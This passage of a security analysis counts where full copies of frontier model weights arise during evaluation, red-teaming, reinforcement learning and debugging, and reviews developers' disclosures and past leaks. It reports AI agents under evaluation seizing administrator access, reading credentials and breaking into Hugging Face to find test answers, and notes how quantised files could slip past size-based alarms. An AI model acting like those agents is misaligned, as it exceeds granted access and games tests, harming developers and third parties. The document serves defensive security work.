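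| Task | Must a machine load the full weights? | Where? | What can remain afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a checkpoint during training | Yes, for each checkpoint | Inference server or evaluation machine | The checkpoint, and perhaps a second copy on the machine that scored it |
| Running a benchmark through an endpoint | Yes, but a server already in use is enough | Inference server | Questions and answers |
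| Generating attempts in reinforcement learning | Yes, with new values after each update | Every group of inference machines in the run | No file, or full sets and updates in shared storage |
| Red-teaming by prompts | Yes, but a server already in use is enough | Inference server | Conversations |
| Red-teaming by fine-tuning | Yes | Training machines, then an inference server | A second full set, or a small file of changes |
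| Interpretability (research into a model's inner workings) | Usually | Research machines with direct access | Recordings of internal values, and perhaps a local copy |
| Debugging a crash | Only if the fault depends on the weights | The machines that crashed, or similar ones | Crash dumps |
| Debugging speed | Usually the full size, but seldom the real values | Machines like those in production | Timing records |

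The entries are based on what each task requires, so a real setup may involve more copies of the weights. For example, a red team might want its own server to avoid slowing down customers' requests, and that server would load another copy.

Even a large benchmark may need only one loaded copy of the weights. Poolside runs each benchmark four times, with a sandbox for every task. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, that makes about 2,000 sandboxes, all of which could use the same copy.

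Fine-tuning is different. A red team may fine-tune a model to find out how easily somebody with access to its weights could train its safeguards away. The training machines have to load all the weights but needn't change them all. A common method, LoRA, leaves a table of $d \times d$ weights as it is and learns two thin tables, of $d \times r$ and $r \times d$ numbers, whose product it adds to the original. The new numbers, as a share of the old ones, are

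$$\frac{2dr}{d^2} = \frac{2r}{d}$$

With $d = 10{,}000$ and $r = 16$, the share is 0.32%, so the changes to a 2 TB model would take up about 6.4 GB. That file is useless without the original weights. But engineers sometimes merge the changes into the model to make it simpler to run. The red team then has a second 2 TB model without safeguards, and losing it would probably be worse than losing the original.

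Interpretability researchers study the intermediate numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next, and sometimes alter them as the model runs. An ordinary endpoint doesn't allow this, so Thiergart and colleagues place this research inside the weight enclave. If each of 100 layers passes on 10,000 numbers at two bytes each, recording them takes 2 MB per token, or 2 TB for a million tokens. A monitor that checks only the volume of data leaving a research machine couldn't distinguish these recordings from the weights.

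Most crashes are unrelated to the values of the weights. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) examines two computing clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory, mostly through records from 2023. Of the 2,575 failures in its table of common types, about 73% were script errors, such as a missing file or a mistake in the code. An engineer can often find such an error from the error message and the code alone, though she may reload a checkpoint to confirm that the repaired job runs.

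Some faults do change the weights. A large training run usually trains several identical copies of the model in parallel. Poolside periodically hashes each copy and compares the hashes, since a difference can reveal a chip that makes arithmetic errors without crashing. In one run, Poolside traced corrupted calculations to a single machine. The comparison requires only the short hashes, so nobody has to copy the weights to a debugging machine.

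When engineers debug a model's speed, the sizes of its weight tables usually matter more than the numbers in them. The real numbers can still matter in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token, because the weights determine which experts are busiest. Poolside's smaller model, XS.2, chooses 8 of 256 experts in most of its layers.

### One chip has a fragment

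The chips that do most of an AI model's calculations are known as accelerators. With 192 GB of memory on each, the 2 TB model needs at least

$$\frac{2{,}000\ \text{GB}}{192\ \text{GB per accelerator}} \approx 10.4, \text{ so } 11 \text{ accelerators}$$

Eleven accelerators would leave little memory for the conversations in progress. Servers often have eight accelerators, so a developer would probably use two servers and put a sixteenth of the weights (125 GB) on each of the 16 accelerators.

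Other parts of the same server may hold the full weights. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) traces a saved checkpoint from the accelerators through the server's ordinary memory and local disk to external storage, such as a shared file system. Loading a checkpoint follows the same route in reverse. *CloakLM* notes that an inference server moves the weights from ordinary memory to its accelerators when it starts and keeps them there for as long as the service runs.

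Each of the two servers needs only half of the weights, but a simple loading program may download every file to the local disk and then pick out the parts that server needs. Both disks would then have the complete model, although neither server could run it alone. The shared storage also has the complete model, probably in many versions.

A smaller model is easier to take whole. M.1's 452 GB of weights would fit in the memory of three accelerators of this size, so a single server could hold the full weights in accelerator memory as well as on disk.

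### Evaluation jobs in Shanghai

The Shanghai records are now history, but they include a rare count of evaluation jobs. The newer of the two clusters, Kalos, had 302 servers with eight accelerators each. Between March and August 2023, according to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, the work there divided as follows:

| Type of job | Share of jobs | Share of accelerator time |
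|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Pretraining (the long first stage of training) | 3.2% | 94.0% |

The number of jobs is a poor measure of how many copies of the weights the laboratory stored. The laboratory scored every checkpoint during pretraining on around 60 sets of test questions. Kalos ran about 20,000 jobs on accelerators, of which about 18,600 were evaluations. If each evaluation tested one checkpoint on one set of questions, they covered only about 310 checkpoints. The laboratory may have deleted many of those, or kept others that it had finished testing. The number of pretraining jobs, roughly 640, is no better a measure, because one long job can save hundreds of checkpoints and one that fails at the start saves none.

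At first, each evaluation job fetched its own copy of the model from shared storage. For one coding test on a 7-billion-parameter model, loading the model and preparing the data took more than a minute, or 29.5% of the job's time. Jobs on the same server also slowed each other down because they shared one connection to the storage.

The laboratory then wrote a program that loads the model once into each server's memory. All the evaluation jobs on that server read it from there, and the program deletes the files when the jobs finish. In a test with 63 sets of questions, this and other scheduling changes made the whole evaluation 1.3 times as fast on one server and 1.8 times as fast on four. On four servers, the 63 jobs could share four temporary copies instead of fetching the model 63 times. The engineers made these changes for speed, but fewer downloads also mean fewer machines and moments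 at which the model can leak.

Temporary copies can remain after a job fails if the deletion doesn't work in that case. About 6.7% of the evaluation jobs in Kalos ran into errors, which would be around 1,250 of the estimated 18,600.

More recent systems also test checkpoints while training continues. Poolside automatically schedules evaluations for every training experiment and runs the checkpoints on the same inference software it uses to serve customers. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the company Cursor, describes a set of inference machines for evaluation. To score a training step, the system assigns accelerators to these machines and copies the checkpoint to them from another region. This puts a full set of weights in a second location, even if many benchmarks share that copy.

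### New weights after every training step

Reinforcement learning can create more copies of the weights than benchmarking does. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes how training and inference can either take turns on the same accelerators, so the weights hardly have to move, or run simultaneously on separate ones. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers of agents often choose separate accelerators because generating attempts takes over 70% of the time and suits different hardware from training. The inference machines then hold their own copy of the model and need new weights before each batch of attempts.

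Early systems saved each new version of the weights to a shared file system, which could take tens of minutes, according to *Every Step Evolves* (2025). Newer ones can send the weights directly from one group of accelerators to the other. Published measurements show that the route affects how long a transfer takes. *fabric-lib* (2025) and *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describe direct transfers, while Jiang and colleagues timed full copies that went through cloud storage between two Amazon regions.

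| Measurement | Size | Route | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *fabric-lib* | 1 trillion parameters | Direct | 1.3 seconds |
| *FlashNext-RL* | About 260 GB | Direct | 15–18 seconds |
| Jiang and colleagues | 247.2 GB | Cloud storage | 12.5 minutes |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1 trillion parameters | Cloud storage | 87.5 minutes |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the systems used different hardware and the last two figures exclude saving and loading. But they show that a developer with a fast internal network has a strong reason to send weights directly instead of through storage. A direct transfer doesn't have to leave a file behind. Poolside sends updated weights straight to the accelerators of every inference machine in the run, without passing them through ordinary memory or cloud storage.

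Reinforcement learning multiplies the copies of the weights in memory. In *FlashNext-RL*, the training machines update six inference engines after every step, so there are at least seven sets of weights during the run. Each engine also keeps its own copy of a 95 GiB table that the training machines never send, so somebody who intercepted only the transfers would have an incomplete model.

Transferring weights through storage leaves files that someone with a stolen key could open, as Uber's backups did. For Composer 2, the training system uploads updated weights to a shared storage folder at every step, and inference clusters in the United States and Europe download them and rebuild the model. This lets the developer use accelerators wherever they are available, but it also makes the security of the weights depend on every person and system with permission to read the folder.

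Systems of this kind can save time by sending only the changes. Jiang and colleagues measured six openly available models and found that just 0.6–1.2% of the stored numbers changed in a training step. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) sends such changes through shared storage and applies them to the model already in the inference machines' memory, which avoids rebuilding a complete file for each version.

A file of changes is useless without the version it starts from, so stealing one doesn't give a thief the model. But a thief who already has a full set of weights could keep it up to date by stealing each new file of changes, which might be something like 1% of the size. An egress limit low enough to stop the first theft may still be too high to stop the updates.

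The training machines also have to store the previous version of the weights to work out the changes. Jiang and colleagues' system keeps it in ordinary memory. For a model with 550 billion parameters, each of 32 training processes holds about 36 GB, which adds up to another full set of weights.

The draft SL5 standard would rule out continuous transfers of full weights between distant sites. Thiergart and colleagues require each weight enclave to be in a single facility and any transfer above the enclave's outgoing limit to travel on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that training across several sites may become infeasible, and offer one speculative alternative, which is reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates once a day on physical media.

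### Caches, converted files and crash dumps

A task can leave weights behind even if nobody meant to keep them. Software that fetches a model by name commonly stores the files in a cache, a folder on the local disk, so that the model loads faster next time. When the program ends, the accelerators' memory is freed, but the cache remains until a person or program deletes it. If an engineer later gives the machine to a colleague, the colleague may get the model with it.

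Converting weights for inference can create another copy. Training and inference software split and arrange the same weights differently, as *WeightBridge* (2026) explains, so the inference machines can't use the training machines' pieces as they are. *FlashNext-RL* rearranges the weights during the transfer. An engineer who instead runs a conversion program on a saved checkpoint ends up with two full sets on disk, and may forget about the one she no longer needs.

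Developers also make smaller versions through quantisation, which stores each number less precisely. The usual two bytes per parameter become one byte or half a byte:

| Bytes per parameter | Size at a trillion parameters | Accelerators of 192 GB needed | Time to leave at 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 TB | 11 | 200 days |
| 1 | 1 TB | 6 | 100 days |
| 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 3 | 50 days |

Poolside made three quantised versions of XS.2 and reports only a marginal loss of quality. In one of them it kept the last 10 of the model's 40 layers at a higher precision, so the savings were somewhat smaller than the table suggests. Poolside published the weights of XS.2, so a thief would gain nothing from these files. For a closed model, though, a half-byte version could be nearly as useful as the original. It would be a quarter of the size, so it would be easier to remove, and a search for 2 TB files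 would miss it.

Quantised versions also need their own tests. Poolside's failed attempts at quantisation showed up mostly in benchmarks for coding agents and much less in simple question-and-answer tests. A developer that tests thoroughly will therefore load each version and may keep several until it has chosen one.

Whether a crash dump includes weights depends on what it saves and when the crash happens. An ordinary dump saves a program's memory on the server, not the memory of the accelerators. If an inference program crashes while loading the model, the dump may include some or all of the weights. A dump from a crash an hour later may include none, if the program has released that memory. Training programs that deliberately keep weights in server memory, as in the system of Jiang and colleagues, carry more risk because a full dump of one process could include its 36 GB share.

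Engineers can also save the memory of an accelerator. In the example with 16 chips, a full dump of one chip's memory would contain a sixteenth of the weights. But a fault in one part of a large job often stops the rest, and if every process then writes a dump to the same folder, that folder may contain the complete model. This risk is inferred from how the software uses memory, not from evidence that anyone has stolen weights this way. Even in the Storm-0558 case, theft from a crash dump was only a hypothesis.

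### Sixty days of checkpoints

Stored checkpoints can outnumber all of these copies. A developer who keeps one checkpoint a day during a 60-day training run ends up with 60 full sets of weights. At 2 TB each, they take up 120 TB.

The files are usually larger, because a checkpoint from which training can resume needs more than the weights. It also includes the optimiser state, the training program's record of how it has been adjusting each weight. With the widely used Adam method, *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* counts 2 bytes per parameter for the weights and 12 for the optimiser state. The 12 bytes are normally a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages, one of its recent adjustment signals and one of their squares, at 4 bytes each. For a trillion parameters, the checkpoint comes to

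$$10^{12} \times (2 + 12)\ \text{bytes} = 14\ \text{TB}$$

Other training methods store less. Whatever the method, a thief who only wants to run the model can leave the optimiser state and take 2 TB of the 14 TB, so an alarm set to trigger on a 14 TB transfer would not protect the weights.

Training programs save more often than once a day, because a crash loses all the work since the last save. The Shanghai laboratory measured its system with a save every 30 minutes. Over 60 days that would be 2,880 saves, so the number of copies depends mainly on what the developer deletes:

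| Checkpoints kept | Full sets after 60 days | Weights alone | With optimiser state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every save | 2,880 | 5,760 TB | 40,320 TB |
| One a day | 60 | 120 TB | 840 TB |
| The latest ten | 10 | 20 TB | 140 TB |

Cost will probably stop a developer from keeping every checkpoint, but developers have good reasons to keep more than the latest one. When training goes wrong, the Shanghai system returns to an earlier healthy checkpoint and skips the data that followed it. Poolside averaged the ten most recent checkpoints to produce the final base version of XS.2. It also points out that engineers can start from one checkpoint several times to compare different mixtures of training data.

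Storing sixty checkpoints behind one key doesn't make a theft sixty times as likely. Deleting the early checkpoints, which are poor models, saves space but removes little of the risk, because the late ones are worth the most to a thief and researchers are most likely to copy them to other machines.

Counting large files can also underestimate how many versions of a model are stored. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a system that keeps the ten latest full checkpoints, the 100 latest files of changes, and any older checkpoint those changes still depend on, and automatically deletes the rest. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a full checkpoint takes up 14 GB and a file of changes 108 MB, so the stored files normally total at most about 151 GB. Only ten of the files are complete models, but anyone who copied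 the folder could rebuild around a hundred versions.

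## What developers have disclosed about copies of weights

No frontier developer is known to have published how many of its evaluation, red-team and debugging setups hold a full set of weights. Developers publish policies on who may access the weights, and occasionally accounts of what they did after an incident. The incident accounts are more useful for counting copies, because a developer has to find the copies of a model before it can lock the model down.

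### Locking down a model family at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes most of this activity to a research model that only a few of its staff used and that it never meant to release. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI describes how it secured the weights of this model and closely related models. The sequence below also includes a public update from July.

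| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Received the alert that led it to the agents, and began stopping the evaluation |
| By 23 July | Locked down the weights of the model family, after staff reported shutting down everything that used them |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference related to the research model and the models derived from it |
| 28 July | Announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access |
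| 29 July | Shut down a further checkpoint from the same family, which it had found after the lockdown |
| No date given | Isolated the family's checkpoints in restricted storage, removed copies from "their original research locations" and began rekeying |

The checkpoint of 29 July shows that the first sweep was incomplete. OpenAI calls it "low-traffic", which suggests that a server was still using it to answer occasional requests six days after the lockdown, since a checkpoint that was only in storage would have had no traffic. OpenAI doesn't explain how it missed the checkpoint, but a server that hardly anyone uses is easy to overlook, like the Test2 account at Data Cymru.

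One day before that shutdown, OpenAI (2026) had said publicly that the research model was deactivated and encrypted. This may well have been true, since the remaining checkpoint could have been a different member of the model family. But a close relative of a model can be nearly as valuable to a thief as the model itself, so finding out whether a developer has contained a model requires asking about every checkpoint in the family.

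OpenAI's phrase "original research locations" is evidence that the family's checkpoints were in more than one place, but each checkpoint may have been stored only once. OpenAI also doesn't say what it counts as a location. This matters for security because an intruder could try to break into each research machine separately, while folders in one storage system may all depend on one key. The number of copies and how many of them belonged to evaluations are unknown.

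Rekeying means encrypting the files again with new keys. It helps if an intruder has an old key but hasn't yet copied the files it opens. An intruder who already has both can still read the copied files. OpenAI wrote that it had begun rekeying but gave no date for finishing.

On 19 July the agents also read 956 stored credentials. OpenAI names a few of these, including some for its security monitoring tool, but doesn't say whether any of the 956 could have opened checkpoint storage. If any could, the agents may have been able to reach the weights without touching a machine that ran the model, as Uber's intruders reached its backups. Otherwise, the number is alarming for reasons unrelated to the weights. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* repeats the figure but doesn't mention weights.

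OpenAI states that the incident did not affect customer data or its products, but its technical report contains no similar statement about weights. A commentary titled *…but have the weights left the server?* demands that OpenAI show that the model didn't copy itself to someone else's computer, though it concedes that such copying doesn't seem very likely.

There are good reasons to agree with him. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the answers to their tests, which a copy of their own weights would not have contained. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives was 731 MB, and a 2 TB model is about 2,700 times as large. But outsiders can rely only on OpenAI's description. Someone with the network records could settle the question more firmly by adding up the data that left the research infrastructure on each day of the incident. If the total was far below the size of the smallest usable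 version of the model, nobody took the whole model over the network.

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings and brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the models' behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes METR and Redwood's work as an investigation of alignment, meaning why the models acted against their developers' intentions, which is different from searching for copies.

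### Who may open the weights at OpenAI

OpenAI says in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* that it has to put copies of weights on research infrastructure so that researchers can train models. It also acknowledges that this infrastructure and the credentials used to access it are potential targets for attackers.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) says that researchers at the time had to request permission to read storage containing weights through an internal program called AccessManager. More than one person had to approve the request, and the permission expired after a set period unless somebody renewed it. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* also lists private network links to the storage, restrictions on outgoing traffic, and detection measures that OpenAI keeps confidential.

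Expiring permissions remove access from unused accounts without anyone having to remember them, but they don't delete copies that already exist. If a researcher has copied a checkpoint to a research machine's disk, she may lose permission to fetch it again while the copy stays there. To remove it, the company needs a separate deadline for deleting the copy, like the three-day limit on the shop's thirty customer records. OpenAI's 2024 description doesn't mention one.

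A more recent document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It says that OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and monitors and logs access to them. Staff need multi-factor authentication, and some access needs approval from several people. OpenAI separately restricts access through an interface to authorised staff and limits how fast they can send requests.

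This is close to the distinction between a storage key and a query key. It also means OpenAI may already hold much of the information needed for a count. If its logs record every time somebody reads a checkpoint, an analyst could list the machines that have received one. She would then have to check which machines still have it, since download logs don't necessarily record deletions. OpenAI hasn't published a list of the machines that have received a checkpoint or of those that still have one.

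OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026, partly because of the July incident and partly because it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was about to release, had critical hacking abilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) announced stronger protection and encryption for the weights of the company's more capable models. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

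Eleven days later, a "significant number" of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to stricter environments, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that a person or program keeps all the time. These privileges don't contradict the 2024 expiry rule, which covered sensitive resources such as weight storage, because they may have belonged to programs or given access to other resources.

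Even if OpenAI published the number of paused workloads, it would not equal the number of copies, because many workloads can share one server. According to the August post, OpenAI paused some "frontier model inference in research clusters" immediately after the incident. A cluster needs the weights to perform inference, so it is reasonable to infer that more than one research cluster held a full set of some frontier model's weights. That would mean at least two copies, but the true number could be much higher.

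OpenAI also says that its research workloads often lack the safeguards it uses in production. It is referring to measures such as safety classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests and answers. A research server could lack these and still be well protected against theft, so the statement doesn't show that research copies of the weights are less secure. The August posts show that many research environments fell short of the standard OpenAI now wants for Astra, but there is no public information on how they compared with the servers that handle customers' requests.

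### What Anthropic and others have published

Anthropic's published controls are similar. Its report on its ASL-3 protections, which are designed to keep weights safe from attackers without state backing, lists two-party authorisation and controls on outgoing bandwidth. A bandwidth limit is useful when nobody knows how many copies exist, because it slows the removal of every copy on the network behind it, including any that staff have forgotten. It doesn't protect a copy outside that network, such as one at a partner's data centre, unless the partner has its own limit.

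In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says it wants "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical development work by 1 January 2027, which AI systems would then search for signs of theft or sabotage. Since this is still a goal, Anthropic probably doesn't have one complete record yet. If so, counting the copies of its weights would require someone to combine several teams' records, and the count would miss any copy that no team had recorded.

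In the October 2026 update, Anthropic says it has built a prototype of how its main work would run under extreme security, and that it plans to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon. A second prototype checks that the answers from its production servers come from a specific set of weights. This could confirm that a known server is running the right model, but it can't detect a copy on a machine that nobody is checking. Anthropic also aims to broadly harden its internal systems against weight theft by July 2027.

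Other developers described their approaches in 2025. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, only a core research team could access a high-risk model, and only a small number of experts could access a critical-risk model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended stronger protection for weights as models gained dangerous abilities, on a scale based on RAND's security levels. In its *Risk Management Framework*, xAI aimed to protect its most important model information from a motivated attacker without state backing. The companies may have tightened these rules since.

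Limiting how many people can access model weights is valuable, but it doesn't limit how many copies exist. A core team of ten can keep a hundred checkpoints on twenty machines. A thousand engineers who are only allowed to query a model can share one server without any of them needing permission to read the weights.

Developers also have a security reason to limit what they disclose. Anthropic leaves parts of its roadmap out of the public version, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections, though all its full-time employees can read the complete text. A thief could use a list of the machines that hold weights to choose a target, so security is a strong reason not to publish one. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the total number of copies, because an attacker who learns that a company has forty still doesn't know where to find one and probably assumed there were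 several.

### What outside testers receive

Developers also let outsiders test their models, sometimes before release. If a developer sends a tester the weights, another organisation has a copy and has to guard it. If the tester only sends questions to an endpoint, the weights stay with the developer. Published statements describe the following kinds of access:

| Outsiders | What the developer gives them | Does the work need a copy outside the developer? |
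|---|---|---|
| Testers of hacking abilities, for Anthropic | Pre-release models with reduced safeguards | No |
| Government agencies and safety organisations, for OpenAI | Astra, for tests of its abilities | No, if they test by sending tasks |
| METR and Redwood Research, for OpenAI | Material for a review of the July incident | No |
| METR, for Anthropic | An internal draft and answers to questions | No |
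| Embedded evaluators, for Anthropic | Deeper access to models and internal information | No, if they work on Anthropic's systems |

The last column is inferred from the task, since these statements don't describe every technical arrangement. A tester who wants to fine-tune a model or record its internal values needs more access than an ordinary endpoint gives, but the developer can run that work on its own machines. A copy outside the developer is necessary only if someone requires the model to run elsewhere, for example because a government's test questions are classified.

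Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company's public models have classifiers that block prohibited hacking in real time. Some testers work with models that have weaker restrictions of this kind, to learn what the model could do without them. Reduced safeguards are no evidence that a tester holds a copy of the weights, because a developer can switch off a classifier without moving the weights.

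After its models caused incidents in test environments run by other organisations, Anthropic asked all organisations that run such tests to agree to a list of recommended practices. An agent that escapes from such an environment may attack other companies, but its weights can stay on Anthropic's inference server. OpenAI likewise promised in August to recommend security controls to outside testers for its riskier evaluations.

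Contractors who rate a model's answers or write training examples are a larger group. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident that Anthropic confirmed after an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They used it to query models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, but nobody took any weights.

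This was a query key. The contractors' route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks they could reach Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. If the contractors had obtained a key to the checkpoint store, that response could have come weeks too late to prevent copying of the weights. The 133 million chats in the headline don't measure how many copies existed.

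In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators within the company and give them deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It plans to publish a policy proposal by 15 December that covers what access such evaluators need, who pays them and how they stay independent. If the evaluators work on Anthropic's own systems, they can study a model closely without an extra copy of its weights outside the company. They may still need a separate server inside Anthropic, for instance to run an unusual version of the model, and that server would hold a copy of the weights.

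Evaluators can also check a company's claims without access to the model. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it assesses the danger from its models given their abilities and its own protections. METR assessed part of one such report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For that assessment, Anthropic gave METR the draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that rest on this unpublished evidence. A reviewer with similar access could check a company's count of copies, which would require storage records and network logs but not the weights.

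### Recorded leaks of weights

The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of independent experts, states that no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. At least three well-known leaks happened before then, so whether this is true depends on what counts as theft and which models the statement covers.

NovelAI sells a service that generates stories and pictures. In October 2022 an intruder broke into its code repositories, and files that included the weights of its image models soon circulated online. The company confirmed the intrusion and the leak of proprietary software.

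In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone put the weights online for anyone to download.

In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a language model to Hugging Face under the name "Miqu". The French developer Mistral had trained the model, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a quantised version of an old model.

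| Leak | Who held the leaked copy | How it got out | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | The developer | An intruder took it | Theft by intrusion |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Probably an approved recipient | Somebody shared it without permission | Unauthorised sharing |
| Miqu, 2024 | A customer | The customer's employee uploaded it | Unauthorised sharing |

The LLaMA and Miqu leaks are consistent with the International AI Safety Report if theft requires a break-in. Both developers had deliberately shared the copies, and the recipients, or someone close to them, broke the conditions. RAND's earlier count of one or two leading models that had leaked irreversibly is also consistent with the report, since a model can leak without an intruder.

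The NovelAI leak is harder to reconcile with the statement. The company admitted that an intruder got in, and people downloaded the weights and used them. Its announcement mentioned software and source code but not the weights, though this still seems enough to count as confirmation because anyone who ran the leaked model could see what it was. The statement is too broad as a claim about AI models in general, but it is plausible if it covers only the leading general-purpose models. That would exclude NovelAI's image model, which the company had adapted from Stable Diffusion, whose weights were already public.

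The two language models also show how small a complete leak can be. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, or 130 GB at two bytes each. Miqu had 70 billion, which would take up 35 GB at half a byte each, less than 2% of the 2 TB example. Frontier models are probably much larger now, so a thief would have to copy more data, although quantised versions reduce the difference.

None of the three leaks is known to have come from a system for evaluation, red-teaming or debugging, but three cases are too few to show that such systems are safe. These leaks also became known because somebody made the files public, and a rival company or a state that steals weights for its own use has no reason to publish them. Kiddicare learned about its theft only when the thieves sent messages to its customers, and someone who runs a stolen model privately may never do anything so visible.

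Several incidents in 2026 came close to model weights or might have, but none is a confirmed theft of them. In May, attackers compromised a widely used open-source library and, through it, two employee devices at OpenAI. They took a limited number of credentials from code repositories, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had compromised its intellectual property, which would presumably include its weights. The theft from Meta's repositories in October also exposed credentials. Anthropic's contractors had a query key. The July incident involved administrator access, and it is still unclear what the agents could have reached.

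Hugging Face stores private models for many developers, so the break-in there could have led to the theft of other companies' weights. OpenAI's list of what its agents took or opened includes four code repositories, production credentials and parts of some private datasets, but no models.

In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) defines the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is harmed. A rule based on this definition would improve the record of future thefts that developers notice, but it would not reveal how many copies of the weights they keep.

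### What a real frequency would require

Developers can produce exact counts when they have a reason to. After its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three such incidents. This figure counts runs, not copies of weights. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, complains that the company hadn't fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered. Without that information, nobody can tell what total the runs are a share of. The office also says the company hasn't answered which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

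The missing statistic is a fraction:

$$f = \frac{\text{setups that hold a full set of weights}}{\text{all setups for evaluation, red-teaming and debugging}}$$

Both numbers depend on what counts as a setup. Suppose a developer has four projects. One runs a benchmark in 2,000 sandboxes and another red-teams the model from a single machine, and both query a server that also handles customers' requests. The third fine-tunes its own copy of the model on one training machine, and the fourth, a debugging project, has an old checkpoint cached on another machine. The developer therefore has two extra copies of the weights, which are in two of four setups (50%) if each project counts as a setup, or two of 2,003 (0.1%) if each sandbox or machine does.

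A sensible definition of a setup would be everything that serves one project, including its machines, storage and accounts. A shared inference server would count as a separate setup, because otherwise each project that uses it would seem to have its own copy. The developer should publish the number of copies along with the fraction $f$, because it could lower $f$ without deleting any checkpoints by starting more projects that need no weights.

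The developer then has to decide what it means to hold a full set. A practical test is whether somebody who controlled the setup could put together a working model without getting anything from elsewhere:

| What the setup contains | How to classify it |
|---|---|
| Complete weights on one machine, or spread over several | Holds a full set |
| A complete quantised version | Holds a full set |
| A file of changes and the version it starts from | Holds a full set |
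| A file of changes alone | Doesn't hold one |
| One accelerator's share in a crash dump | Doesn't hold one, unless the other shares are there too |
| A credential that can download the weights | Doesn't hold one, but can fetch it |
| Only a query key | Doesn't hold one and can't fetch it |

Setups that can fetch a full set of weights need a separate count. If the developer left them out, a research machine with a key to the whole checkpoint store would look as harmless as one that can only query the model. Counting them as copies would push the total above the number of files that exist. With a separate count, OpenAI could have said how many of the 956 credentials opened weight storage, even if none did.

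The risk of theft also grows with time, so it makes sense to multiply each copy by the number of days it exists. Fifty copies that last an hour each add up to about two copy-days, while a forgotten copy that stays on a disk for a year adds 365. A count at midnight on one day would include the forgotten copy but miss most copies that exist for an hour while a test runs. Counting every copy made during the year would give the forgotten copy the same weight as one that lasted an hour.

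The hardest part is finding copies that aren't in anyone's records. OpenAI was searching urgently, for one family of models, and still found another checkpoint after the lockdown. A developer can estimate how many it has missed by running two independent searches, a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose the first search finds $n_1$ copies, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ copies appear in both. The estimated total is

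$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

If the first search finds 40 copies, the second finds 35, and 28 appear in both, then the second search found 70% of the copies that the first found. If it also found 70% of all copies, there are 50 in total. The two searches together found 47, so about three are still missing.

This works only if the searches are independent. If both start from the same list of storage systems, both will miss any copy on an unlisted machine, and the estimate will be too low. One search could use the checkpoint store's access logs to find every machine that ever downloaded a model, while the other scans disks for files that look like weights, including small quantised ones. An outside reviewer could compare the two sets of results and confirm the total without seeing the weights or publishing the locations.

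## Testing and debugging with fewer copies of the weights

The shop can mask its customer data by changing Nora O'Brien's name to Jane Hill, and still test its address labels. Masking doesn't work for a model's weights, because the behaviour that a tester wants to observe is also what a thief wants to steal. If an engineer changed the weights enough to make a copy worthless to a thief, the model would no longer behave like the original, and her test would be invalid.

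Some changes disguise a model's weights without affecting its behaviour. An engineer can shuffle the units within a layer and reorder the next layer to match. The resulting file looks different but gives the same answers, apart from tiny rounding differences, so a thief who took it would have a working model. Quantisation doesn't prevent this either, and a thief might prefer the smaller file.

Developers can still avoid many copies of the weights, because a lot of testing and debugging doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, and much of the rest needs only its outputs.

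### Random weights, small models and shared servers

| Work | Substitute for a separate copy | What the substitute misses |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging speed and memory use | Random weights of the right shape | Faults that depend on the real values |
| Debugging the programs that train and test models | A small published model | Faults that appear only at full size |
| Benchmarks and red-teaming by prompts | An endpoint on a shared server | Anything visible only inside the model |
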